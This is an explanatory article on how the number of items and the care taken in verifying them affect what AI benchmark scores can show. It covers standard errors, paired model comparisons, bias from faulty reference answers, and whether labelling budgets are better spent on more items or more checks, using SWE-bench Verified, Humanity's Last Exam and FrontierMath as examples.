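# Building benchmarks with expert annotation and double-checking: how many items to collect and how carefully to verify them

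## What an expert-verified test set is and why it is usually small

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. A grader compares the model's answer to each question with one the benchmark's makers consider correct, and the model's score is the share that match. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and policymakers use them to track AI progress. Errors in the benchmark's answers make the scores less accurate. Experts can write and recheck the answers, but this is slow, so the sets they produce usually contain a few hundred or a few thousand questions. Programs, existing records and AI models can supply far more questions in less time, but with less certainty about each answer. Benchmark makers therefore have to balance the number of questions against the certainty of the answers.

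### From a question to a score

An *item* is one question or task together with everything needed to grade an answer to it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a test of programming ability, includes an example from SymPy, an open-source Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The report included the few lines of code that caused the crash.

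The model under test receives this report and a copy of SymPy's code from before the repair, and it must edit the code to fix the problem. Most benchmarks judge success using a *reference answer* (also called a label), which is the answer the grader counts as correct. Coding tasks use hidden tests instead. For the `kernS` item, a new test calls the function on the same input and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1). This test fails on the old code and passes on the code repaired by SymPy's developers. Other tests, which passed both before and after the repair, catch edits that break something else. The *grader*, here a program, runs all the tests and gives the model 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

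The *test set* is the whole collection of such items. If it has $n$ items, and $x_i$ is 1 when item $i$ is solved and 0 otherwise, the score is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, so solving `kernS` adds 0.2 percentage points to the score. When OpenAI released the set in August 2024, its model GPT-4o solved 166 of the 500 items, a score of 33.2%.

A *training set* can consist of the same sort of material as a test set, but developers use it to adjust the model's parameters so that good answers become more likely. They use a test set only to grade the model. An item can't safely be used for both, because if test items or their answers are in the training data, which researchers call *contamination*, a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

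The developers who screened the `kernS` item for OpenAI found nothing wrong with it, because the report is clear and the hidden test covers exactly what the user complained about. Many other items are *faulty*, meaning that they have a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question, or a grader that rejects correct answers. OpenAI's announcement gives an example of a bad grader from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores an option called `copy`. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code issues a deprecation warning with one exact wording, which the library's developers chose in a discussion that the model cannot see, so a model could make the option work properly and still get 0.

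To help locate faults, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a re-examination of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, judges three parts of each item separately: the problem, the answer and the *rationale*, which is the author's worked solution. A problem is valid if it is self-consistent and, given the field's standard conventions, specified well enough to have a unique or properly qualified solution. An answer is valid if it is correct for that problem, including its units and format. A rationale is valid if its reasoning holds and agrees with the final answer. Models can still be graded correctly against a right answer with a flawed rationale, so *HLE-Verified* treats a bad rationale as a warning sign, not as sufficient reason to reject the item.

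### Written, read over, solved

"Expert-verified" can mean that an expert wrote the item, that another expert read it over, or that another expert solved it without seeing the author's answer. These give very different levels of assurance, but descriptions of benchmarks often don't distinguish between them.

One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asks how many paired tendons a small bone in the tail region of hummingbirds supports. The contributor who wrote it supplied a number and a rationale. A biologist can tell within minutes that the wording is precise and that the answer should be a single number. To check whether the number is right, someone has to work through the anatomy, preferably without seeing the contributor's answer, because a reader who follows a given solution step by step can easily repeat its mistake. If two people reach the same number separately, their agreement is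 evidence that the number is correct.

HLE's reviewers mostly read items over instead of solving them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, though auditors later solved a sample of the questions in full. SWE-bench Verified is slightly unusual because its items were not written as exam questions. Users wrote the reports, and project developers wrote the repairs and tests, in the course of ordinary work. Developers hired by OpenAI then rated how clear each report was and how fair its tests were, and estimated how long a repair would take. OpenAI's description of their job does not include writing their own repairs.

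*Double-checking* means having at least one other expert judge an item independently of its author. The checker can read the item over and form their own judgement, but solving it afresh is a stronger check. Either method can produce a disagreement, which does not show who is wrong. *Adjudication* means having another person decide when two experts disagree about an item. Some projects skip this step. OpenAI, for example, had three developers rate each SWE-bench item and used the harshest rating.

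A *verified set* is a test set in which experts have checked every item, though what the check consisted of can differ from one set to another. An *automatic set* is one whose items or reference answers come mainly from programs, existing records or AI models, without an expert check of each. The original SWE-bench, from which OpenAI drew its verified version, is an automatic set. Its 2,294 problems (the count given in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*) all come from public records on the code-sharing site GitHub. Competent people wrote all of that material, but before OpenAI's screening no one had checked item by item whether it made a fair test.

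### Why verified sets stay small

FrontierMath, a set of original problems from most major branches of modern mathematics, has 338 items in its current version, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* by Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, which test whether a model can resolve issues that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. HLE tests expert-level academic knowledge and reasoning with short, closed-ended questions in over a hundred subjects. Its public part is large for a verified set, with 2,500 questions, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI wrote together with a consortium of the exam's contributors.

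The most obvious limit is expert time. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. If the average were only five hours, one independent solution to each of the 338 problems would take 1,690 hours, roughly a working year for one mathematician, and no one mathematician is an expert in all the branches. Writing the problems takes additional time. Screening takes less time per item, but the total is still large. OpenAI employed 93 Python developers, who each had to pass an entry test, and three of them rated each of 1,699 candidate items. They produced 5,097 sets of ratings for a final set of 500 items, or about ten per item kept.

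Money buys some of this time, though perhaps less than one might think. HLE drew on nearly 1,000 contributors and had a prize pool of $500,000, which paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions therefore earned their writers no prize, only the offer of co-authorship on the paper. Professors and researchers donated a great deal of labour, and a project might not be able to count on that every year. FrontierMath needed a sponsor, and Epoch AI reports in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions.

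Review takes hours of work, and it also removes many of the items the experts have produced or gathered. OpenAI's screening threw out 68.3% of the candidates, which left about 540 to choose from. The rule was deliberately strict, and a severe rating from any one of the three developers was enough to discard an item. OpenAI accepts that this probably removed some sound items, but considers the loss worthwhile because it can be more confident in the rest.

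HLE lost the most questions at an earlier stage, when they were screened for difficulty. Contributors had to try each question on several leading AI models, and it went forward only if the models failed on it (for multiple choice, if on average they did worse than random guessing). The HLE consortium logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 reached human reviewers. About 6,000 of those became candidates, which supplied a private set and the 2,500 public questions, fewer than one for every 25 attempts.

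New items have to be difficult because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and items that every model answers correctly no longer distinguish one model from another. Each new generation of models answers more of the questions experts can think up, so the same effort yields fewer usable items, and fewer people are qualified to write or check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes the extreme case, a separate collection of questions that mathematicians have not yet answered, where every solution in effect removes an item from the benchmark. Filtering for difficulty also easily lets through questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The filter therefore increases the need for checking when checking is most expensive.

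Finally, the items have to stay secret, or at least out of training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. The students may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than those who never saw them. SWE-bench items were public from the start, and contamination is one of the two reasons OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the verified set. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems and normally reports scores on the other 326. Those are not fully secret either, because OpenAI has the statements and solutions of the questions it commissioned, apart from 50 held back.

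Secrecy keeps a test set small because the builder cannot take items from textbooks, past exams or public code and has to commission new ones, which OpenAI describes as "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Each additional author or checker is also one more person who has seen the items. Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny. Zhai and colleagues could re-examine all 2,500 HLE questions because they are public, but an outsider who suspects an error in one of the 326 private FrontierMath problems cannot check it.

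### Three uses of a test

Whether a small, carefully checked set is worth paying for depends on its *diagnostic value*, meaning how well the results show what a model can do, where it fails and which of two models is better. These uses are easy to tell apart in the table of HLE results published by the Stanford AIMS Lab. The table has a row for each of 19 AI models and a column for each of 1,792 items. Each cell contains a 1 if the model answered correctly and a 0 if it did not, though 61% of the cells are still empty. The average of a row estimates a model's ability, a comparison of two rows ranks the models, and a single 0 is a failure that someone may want to explain.

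Adding items makes the estimate of a model's accuracy more precise, because the average depends less on which questions happened to be in the set. It does not correct for faults that recur at a steady rate. If one item in ten has a wrong reference answer, a model that answers everything correctly will score about 90%, whether the set has 300 items or 30,000. Zhai and colleagues add that the distortion is worse when faults cluster in particular fields or levels of difficulty.

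Faulty items affect ranking less in one respect, because an item on which both models wrongly lose a point does not change their order. Faults do harm when they favour one model, for instance when it has seen the erroneous answer in training and repeats it. Ranking also requires many items when the models are close, because a small gap between two scores can easily be due to chance.

Explaining an individual failure depends almost entirely on how carefully that item was verified, because even thousands of other items can't show whether the model or the item was at fault. When the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, OpenAI had to ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset. Flawed items account for a larger share of failures as models improve. If 5% of items are impossible to pass, they make up a tenth of the failures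 for a model that scores 50% and half for one that scores 90%.

Size also matters for finding patterns in a model's failures. Engineering makes up 4% of HLE, or about 100 of the 2,500 public questions, so any conclusion from HLE that a model is weak in engineering is based on only those 100.

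## How the number of items and the share of faulty items limit what a score can show

Suppose a model solves half of HLE's roughly 100 engineering questions. If the contributors had written a different 100 questions, equally hard, the same model might have solved 44 or 57. This uncertainty from testing on a limited number of items is called *sampling error*, and it shrinks as the test set grows. Faulty items cause a different error, which a larger set does not reduce. Both errors have simple formulas. Which error matters more depends on whether someone wants to know how good a model is or only which of two models is better.

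### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out long-established formulas for calculating error bars for AI researchers. Most developers at the time published benchmark scores without them. Miller treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of items that someone could have written. The aim is to estimate $p$, the share of that population the model would solve.

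Each item then scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$. The variance of one result, meaning its average squared distance from $p$, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

For $n$ independent items the variances add up to $np(1-p)$. The score is the total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$ and leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this is the *standard error*:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

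When $n$ is large, about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. Because $p$ is unknown, researchers use the observed score instead and report the 95% confidence interval, which is that score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

A score of 80% on 200 items has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points and an interval of ±5.5 points. With 5,000 items, 25 times as many, the interval is ±1.1 points, which is only five times narrower. Halving an interval takes four times as many items. The engineering score of 50% on 100 items has an interval of about ±10 points, and GPT-4o's score of 33.2% on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified has an interval of ±4.1 points.

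The formula requires items to be independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Miller corrected for such clusters, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Since the standard error falls with the square root of $n$, this threefold increase means that DROP's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the standard error nearly doubled. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 items from 12 projects, so its ±4.1 is probably somewhat too narrow as well, but how much depends on how strongly a model's results within a project are correlated.

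A builder who cannot collect more items can have the model answer each one several times. Models often give different answers to the same question, and this randomness adds to the variance of the score. Miller splits the variance into a part due to the choice of items and a part due to the randomness of the answers. Averaging over $K$ tries divides only the second part by $K$. If the chance of solving an item is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two tries per item cut the total variance by a third and four tries cut it by half, but no number of tries cuts it by more than two-thirds. At that limit, 200 items are as informative as 600 items with one try each. Extra tries are useful for an expert-written set because they take computing time but no expert time. They help much less if the model solves some items every time and others never.

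### Comparing two models on the same items

A score is mostly of interest next to another model's score. The simplest comparison treats the two scores as separate measurements and combines their standard errors:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

This throws information away if both models answered the same items. A set that happens to contain many easy items raises both scores, and that piece of luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A *paired comparison* therefore starts from the difference on each item, which is +1 if only model A solves it, −1 if only model B does, and 0 if they both succeed or both fail. If $d$ is the share of items on which the models disagree and $\delta$ is the gap between their scores, the standard error of the gap is

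$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 items (80%) and model B solves 380 (76%). The unpaired formula gives a gap of 4 points with an interval of ±5.1, which includes zero, so B could be the better model. Suppose also that both models solve 355 of the items, neither solves 75, A alone solves 45 and B alone solves 25. Only one model solves each of the remaining 70 items, so $d$ = 14%, and the paired formula gives an interval of ±3.3 for the same data, which excludes zero. The narrower interval depends on the models finding the same items hard, which Miller expects even of unrelated models.

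Miller illustrates the danger of skipping this step with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads on two of three tests, by 3.1 points on the 164 items of HumanEval and by 2.7 points on MGSM, so a reader who counts wins would choose it. After pairing and correcting for clusters, both of these leads are within sampling error, while Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the 5,000 items of MATH exceeds it.

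The same algebra tells a builder how many items to commission. To detect a true gap of $\delta$ four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, the test needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

items. If the models disagree on 14% of items, a gap of 3 points takes about 1,200 items and a gap of 1 point about 11,000. A 500-item set like SWE-bench Verified can reliably detect gaps of a little under 5 points. Miller's own example, for 3 points, comes to 969 items, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That number is on the optimistic side, since it supposes that the tester has removed all the randomness in the models' answers. With one answer per item, and the even spread of difficulty that Miller uses in his other examples, his formula gives about 3,900.

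Items that every model solves, or that every model fails, contribute nothing to $d$, which matters a good deal for hard benchmarks. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson ran 29 models on 513 of HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions. Every model failed 85 of them, which left 428 items for comparing those models. They also found that the test was most precise for middling models and lost much of its precision among the strongest, where developers most want to see differences. Some of the 85 questions may be very hard, but a wrong reference answer would also make every model fail, and response data alone can't separate the two.

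### Below a few hundred items

The 1.96 in the usual interval comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this approximation holds on small benchmarks. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, simulated thousands of test results on sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often the interval contained the true value. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, also fell short of 95%.

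A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points at 100 items is tolerable. The formula fails more visibly when a score is near 0 or 100%, because $p(1-p)$ and the width of the interval then approach zero.

FrontierMath's hardest part, Tier 4, for example, has 43 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Two are public, which leaves 41 for scoring. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98%, which is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41. The usual formula gives a confidence interval of 92.8% to 102.3%, which extends above the maximum possible score. If another model solved all 41, the formula would give 100% plus or minus zero, even though 41 correct answers can't prove that a model will never fail.

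Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, both available in standard software. The *Wilson interval* contains every value of $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed from that $p$ instead of from the score. For 40 out of 41 this gives 87.4% to 99.6%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all values of $p$ as equally likely and updates on the results. After $s$ successes in $n$ items, $p$ has a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$, and its middle 95% here runs from 87.4% to 99.4%. The two intervals are nearly the same, and both include a failure rate of one in eight on problems of this kind. For the imaginary rival with 41 out of 41, the Wilson interval runs from 91.4% to 100%. The two models would differ by one problem, or 2.4 points, which is too little to show which was better.

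Scores of zero, at the other end of the scale, are just as misleading. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The usual formula would give those four a confidence interval of zero width. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 5.3% for them and from 0.8% to 10.1% for GPT-6 Astra, so the ranges overlap considerably. Sampling error is partly beside the point here, because Bloom chose the problems by hand for their interest and difficulty, and solving two open problems is an achievement whatever a different selection would have shown. The intervals matter for the claim that GPT-6 Astra would also do better on another 68 problems.

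Large benchmarks have the same problem as small ones when their results are split by category. Bowyer and colleagues note that an earlier version of FrontierMath spread about 300 problems over 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. In Sharma and colleagues' subset of HLE, engineering had 18 usable questions, chemistry 22 and physics 26, and they declined to interpret models' results in those fields. A score near 50% on 18 questions has an interval of more than 20 points in either direction.

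### How faulty items bias a score

All of this assumed that the grader is right. Suppose now that a share $e$ of the items have a reference answer, or a hidden test, that rejects correct answers. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly by an ideal grader's judgement. On the sound items, a share $1-e$ of the set, the model earns credit with probability $a$. On the faulty ones it earns nothing, whether its answer is right or wrong. Its expected score is therefore

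$$p = a(1-e)$$

and the *bias*, the average distance between the score and the truth, is $-ae$. There is no $n$ in this expression, so collecting more items of the same quality leaves the bias where it was.

The bias is slightly smaller for multiple-choice questions, because a model that picks a wrong option sometimes picks the one that the faulty key marks as correct. With four options, 80% accuracy and 10% faulty items, these accidental matches add about 0.7 points to the score if the wrong choices are spread evenly.

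The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a typical total error. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the numbers in percentage points are these:

| Items | Faulty share | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | −0.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 10% | −8.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| 5,000 | 1% | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 10% | −8.0 | 0.6 | 8.0 |

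A carefully built set of 200 items gives a much closer estimate of a model's accuracy than a carelessly built set of 5,000. The large set's narrow confidence interval makes its error even more misleading. Its expected score is 72%, with an interval of ±1.2 points, so a reader would be almost certain that the model's accuracy lies between 71% and 73% when it is actually 80%. The interval measures only sampling error, and nothing else in the results reveals the error from faulty items. The small set's interval is wide enough to include the true value most of the time.

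The comparison depends heavily on the fault rates. If the large set had a fault rate of about 3.6% instead of 10%, the two sets would be equally accurate, and below that the large set would be better. Only an audit can establish whether a real benchmark is above or below that rate, and several audited sets, including some that experts had already checked, were well above it. Someone who knew $e$ exactly could also recover the true accuracy by dividing the score by $1-e$, but finding $e$ requires checking items too.

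### Why ranking tolerates faults, and when it doesn't

The picture changes if the purpose is to rank two models. Model A has a true accuracy of $a_A$ and model B of $a_B$, and both lose the same share of their correct answers to faulty items. The expected gap between their scores is

$$a_A(1-e) - a_B(1-e) = (1-e)(a_A - a_B).$$

If 10% of items are faulty and always marked wrong, two models that answer 80% and 76% of the sound items correctly will score 72% and 68.4% on average. Both scores are about 8 points too low, but the gap shrinks only from 4 points to 3.6, and the better model is still ahead.

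Faults do make the gap a little harder to detect. Neither model can earn credit on a faulty item, so the models never disagree there and the item adds nothing to a paired comparison. A set of 5,000 items with 10% faults therefore ranks models as well as 4,500 sound items would. If two models disagree on 14% of sound items, that set can reliably detect a gap of about 1.6 points, while the 200-item set with 1% faults can reliably detect only gaps of more than 7 points. The larger set is much better for ranking, even though it was much worse for estimating accuracy. For the same reason, in theory, a fixed labelling budget can improve a ranking more when it is spent on single labels for many items than on repeated labels for fewer.

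The argument has one weak point, the assumption that faults hit both models alike. To drop it, let $g$ be the share of faulty items on which a model earns credit anyway, because its answer matches the erroneous reference answer or slips past the bad grader. The expected gap becomes

$$(1-e)(a_A - a_B) + e(g_A - g_B).$$

Suppose model A's true accuracy is 80% and model B's is 78%, that 10% of items are faulty, and that A never matches a wrong reference answer while B matches 20% of them. A scores 72%, while B scores 72.2% (70.2 points from sound items and 2 from faulty ones), so the worse model ranks higher. Contamination can cause this by helping a model match faulty references. For example, the scikit-learn item's hidden test requires one exact warning message, which a model that has memorized the library's real repair can reproduce word for word. A model may also have an unfair advantage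 if the reference answers came from an earlier model trained on similar data, because it shares that model's habits and mistakes.

Faults can reverse a ranking without any copying if they cluster in one subject. Suppose a test is half chemistry and half mathematics, and a fifth of the chemistry items are faulty but none of the mathematics items are, so the overall fault rate is again 10%. Model A solves 90% of chemistry and 70% of mathematics, an average of 80%. Model B solves 70% and 88%, an average of 79%. The faults reduce A's chemistry score to 72% and B's to 56%, which brings the averages to 71% for A and 72% for B. A loses more because it is better at the subject with the faulty items. In both examples, the true gap between the models was small. Neither mechanism at this strength would have changed the order of models 10 points apart.

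### Near the top of the scale

As models improve, faulty items account for a growing share of their failures. When 5% of items are faulty, that share reaches 84% for a model whose true accuracy is 99%. Ranking by the formula still works at this level, but it obscures differences in failure rate, which may be what users care about most. A model that fails once in 100 questions fails ten times as often as one that fails once in 1,000, yet they would score 94.1% and 94.9% on this test.

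Developers have tended to retire a benchmark at about this stage, assuming that the models' remaining errors are due to faulty items. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether that was true. They gave the questions from all or part of fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models of the time, then inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the reference answer. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. They call the results *platinum benchmarks*, meaning sets clean enough for a perfect score to be possible.

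Faulty questions caused more than half of the apparent model errors in a majority of the old benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues checked. Of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, they removed 27 and corrected three. Models averaged 18.8 errors on the original questions and 4.3 on the cleaned set, so faulty questions had caused about three-quarters of the apparent errors. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they had caused nearly half. The researchers found no faulty questions in two program-generated logic tests, and faults caused only 5% of the errors on a set of high-school mathematics questions from MMLU.

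The failures that remained after cleaning were the models' own mistakes, and nearly every model made some. On the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, OpenAI's o1 made two mistakes at its highest reasoning setting, and the much weaker Mistral Small made 19. The researchers could now look for patterns in these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number, for example giving 738 school buses where 737 were enough. The researchers wrote more problems of the same form and found that it made this mistake 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event in over 85% of cases. In the uncleaned benchmarks, bad questions had outnumbered failures like these, so there was little reason to examine them closely.

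The models in that test date from January 2025 and earlier, so the error counts are out of date. Even with newer models, the method would miss any question on which every model agrees with a wrong reference answer, so the fault counts are minimum figures.

Even a cleaned benchmark must be large to show that a model rarely fails. The simplest of the platinum sets has 150 one-step arithmetic problems, and most of the models made no errors on it. By the Wilson interval, a perfect result on 150 items is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,800 correct answers without a single failure, and one faulty item among them would spoil the result. A builder needs a set that is both large and almost faultless only when measuring scores near 100%.

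*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. They are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each model gets several scores. The ordinary score is the share of single answers that are correct, and the top five of the 18 models reach 96% to 98% on it. The strictest score counts a family only if the model gets all four variants right on every one of four attempts, and the same five models average 85.8% on it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the best result on the strictest score, 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

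Four attempts at each of four variants make sixteen answers per family. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right in only 61% of families. The top models do far better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a limited number of families. Either a real blind spot in the model or a faulty item would produce this pattern.

The strict measure is also unusually sensitive to faults, because one faulty prompt makes its whole family impossible to pass. If one prompt in fifty were faulty and the faults were scattered at random, nearly 8% of families would be impossible to pass, enough to explain every failure of the best model. Sampling error also matters. The relevant sample size is 136 families rather than 544 prompts, which gives the top score an interval of roughly ±4.5 points.

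Kelly and colleagues' other results suggest that not many reference answers were wrong. The top five models passed 100% of families when one success in four attempts was enough, which they could hardly have done if some reference answers rejected every correct response. Ambiguity is harder to rule out. One published prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the forefront of a picture have no steam rising from them, and the answer depends on which mugs count as being in the forefront. A model that included different mugs on the fourth attempt than on the first three could pass the lenient measure but fail the strict one, even if it counted correctly every time.

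Prompt selection adds to this risk. A candidate was kept only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This favours ambiguous questions, much as HLE's difficulty filter favours wrong reference answers. But the prompts need no special knowledge, so almost anyone can check them. A second and third reader for all 544 would cost far less than a second solution to each FrontierMath problem.

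## Dividing a budget between more items and more checks per item

Benchmark builders with a fixed amount of expert time can have experts judge many items once, or a third as many items three times. They have often chosen to repeat the judgements, collecting several labels for each item and using the one that most annotators gave. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that this usually makes a test less likely to rank two models correctly. However, their proof leaves out the work of creating new items, and an expert can take far longer to write an item than to check one.

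### Ranking two models with a fixed number of labels

Dorner and Hardt consider tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Each label is correct with probability $q > 1/2$, and annotators make mistakes independently. The builder can afford $k$ labels, asks an odd number $m$ of annotators about each item, and uses the majority answer as the reference. That leaves $n = k/m$ items. The benchmark compares two models whose true accuracies differ by $\varepsilon$. The builder wants the $m$ that maximises the chance that the more accurate model scores higher.

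As in any paired comparison, the *gap indicator* $G$ is +1 on an item where only the better model earns credit, −1 where only the worse one does, and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the models disagree on a share $d$ of items. With two possible answers, one of the models must be right each time, so the better model is right on a share $(d+\varepsilon)/2$ of all items and the worse one on $(d-\varepsilon)/2$. A correct label gives credit to the model that is right, and an incorrect label gives it to the other. The mean of $G$ is therefore

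$$(2q-1)\left(\frac{d+\varepsilon}{2}-\frac{d-\varepsilon}{2}\right) = (2q-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

Labels that are right 90% of the time shrink a true gap of 4 points to an average of 3.2 points.

A majority of three annotators is right when at least two of them are, which has probability $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$. Substituting this for $q$ multiplies the mean of $G$ by $1+2q(1-q)$. This factor is 1.18 when labels are 90% accurate and approaches its maximum of 1.5 as accuracy falls toward 50%. If the builder instead uses the same number of labels to cover three times as many items, the mean stays the same but the standard error falls by a factor of √3, so the gap becomes 1.73 times as large relative to the noise. Because 1.73 is greater than 1.5, adding items is better at every $q$.

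Suppose two models have accuracies of 80% and 76% and make their mistakes independently, and the builder can afford 1,500 labels that are each right 80% of the time. The better model scores higher about 94% of the time with one label on each of 1,500 items, and about 88% of the time with a majority vote of three labels on each of 500 items.

This comparison of signal and noise is approximate, so Dorner and Hardt base their proof on Cramér's theorem, which gives the rate at which a wrong ranking becomes less likely as the test set grows. For two models with accuracies of 80% and 70% and labels that are right 75% of the time, every further 1,000 labels eventually reduce the chance of a wrong ranking by a factor of about 27 if each label goes to a new item, but only about 8 if each new item gets three labels. More generally, they prove that for any $m$ above 1 and a large enough $n$, single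 labels on $mn$ items are more likely to give the correct ranking than $m$ labels on each of $n$ items.

The theorem applies to sufficiently large test sets but gives no minimum size. To find out whether small sets behave differently, the researchers calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of label accuracy, model accuracy and test size, from 1 to 1,001 items. When the theorem's assumptions held, repeated labels never did better, apart from differences of around one part in a trillion, which the researchers attributed to rounding. They conjecture that the result holds for every $n$.

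Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested the same choice with professional translators. Fifteen systems translated 181 documents into German, and 13 systems translated them into Chinese. Three translators marked the errors in each translation, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers used these ratings to simulate smaller studies, some with one rating per translation and others with two ratings per translation but half as many documents. They measured how often a repeated study preserved every significant difference between systems that the original had found. The studies with single ratings were consistently more stable.

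Having the same translator rate all the translations of a document made the German rankings about twice as stable as assigning translations without that rule, because a harsh translator then penalised every system rather than just a few.

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, give a simple explanation for results like this. They treat each rating as the sum of the model's quality, the item's difficulty and the rater's random error. If difficulty has variance $\sigma_d^2$ and the rater's error has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, then $B$ ratings with $K$ on each item give an average score with variance

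$$\frac{K\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{B}.$$

A second rating of the same item averages out some of the rater's error but none of the variation in difficulty between items. Rating a new item instead averages out both, so one rating per item is best. This applies to the score itself as well as to the ranking, whereas Dorner and Hardt's result applies only to the ranking. It extends to the score because raters' errors in this model are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so they don't bias it as faulty items do.

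A study of image recognition also suggests that model rankings can stay the same despite a lot of label noise. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how researchers there built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as the carefully human-curated ImageNet, by selecting web images using only their caption text. Popular model designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. Because the datasets were equally large, the study does not test how to divide a budget, but it does make single noisy labels look less risky.

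### Conditions that expert benchmarks often fail

According to Dorner and Hardt, a builder may need more than one label per item when a model's exact accuracy matters more than its rank, when new items are costly, or when label errors favour the worse model.

Label errors can favour the worse model, for example through contamination. In the earlier example of models with accuracies of 80% and 76%, only the better model is right on 19.2% of items, and only the worse model is right on 15.2%. If labels are right 80% of the time on the first group and 95% of the time on the second, the worse model leads by 2.2 points on average with single labels, and adding items only makes the wrong ranking more certain. A majority vote of five labels puts the better model ahead by 1.8 points. Even with this kind of bias, though, single labels did better in two-thirds of the combinations that Dorner and Hardt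 tried.

The other two situations are common for expert benchmarks. People read a score on Humanity's Last Exam or FrontierMath as a measure of how much expert-level work a model can do, which a ranking alone can't show. If a model with a true accuracy of 80% takes a test with two possible answers per item and labels that are 90% accurate, it will score 74% on average against single labels and 78.3% against a majority of three. If the budget covers 1,500 labels and the items themselves cost nothing, the typical total error (bias and sampling error together) is 6.1 points for 1,500 items with one label each and 2.5 points for 500 items with three labels each. Three checks per item are therefore much better than one for estimating a model's accuracy, even though they are worse for ranking models.

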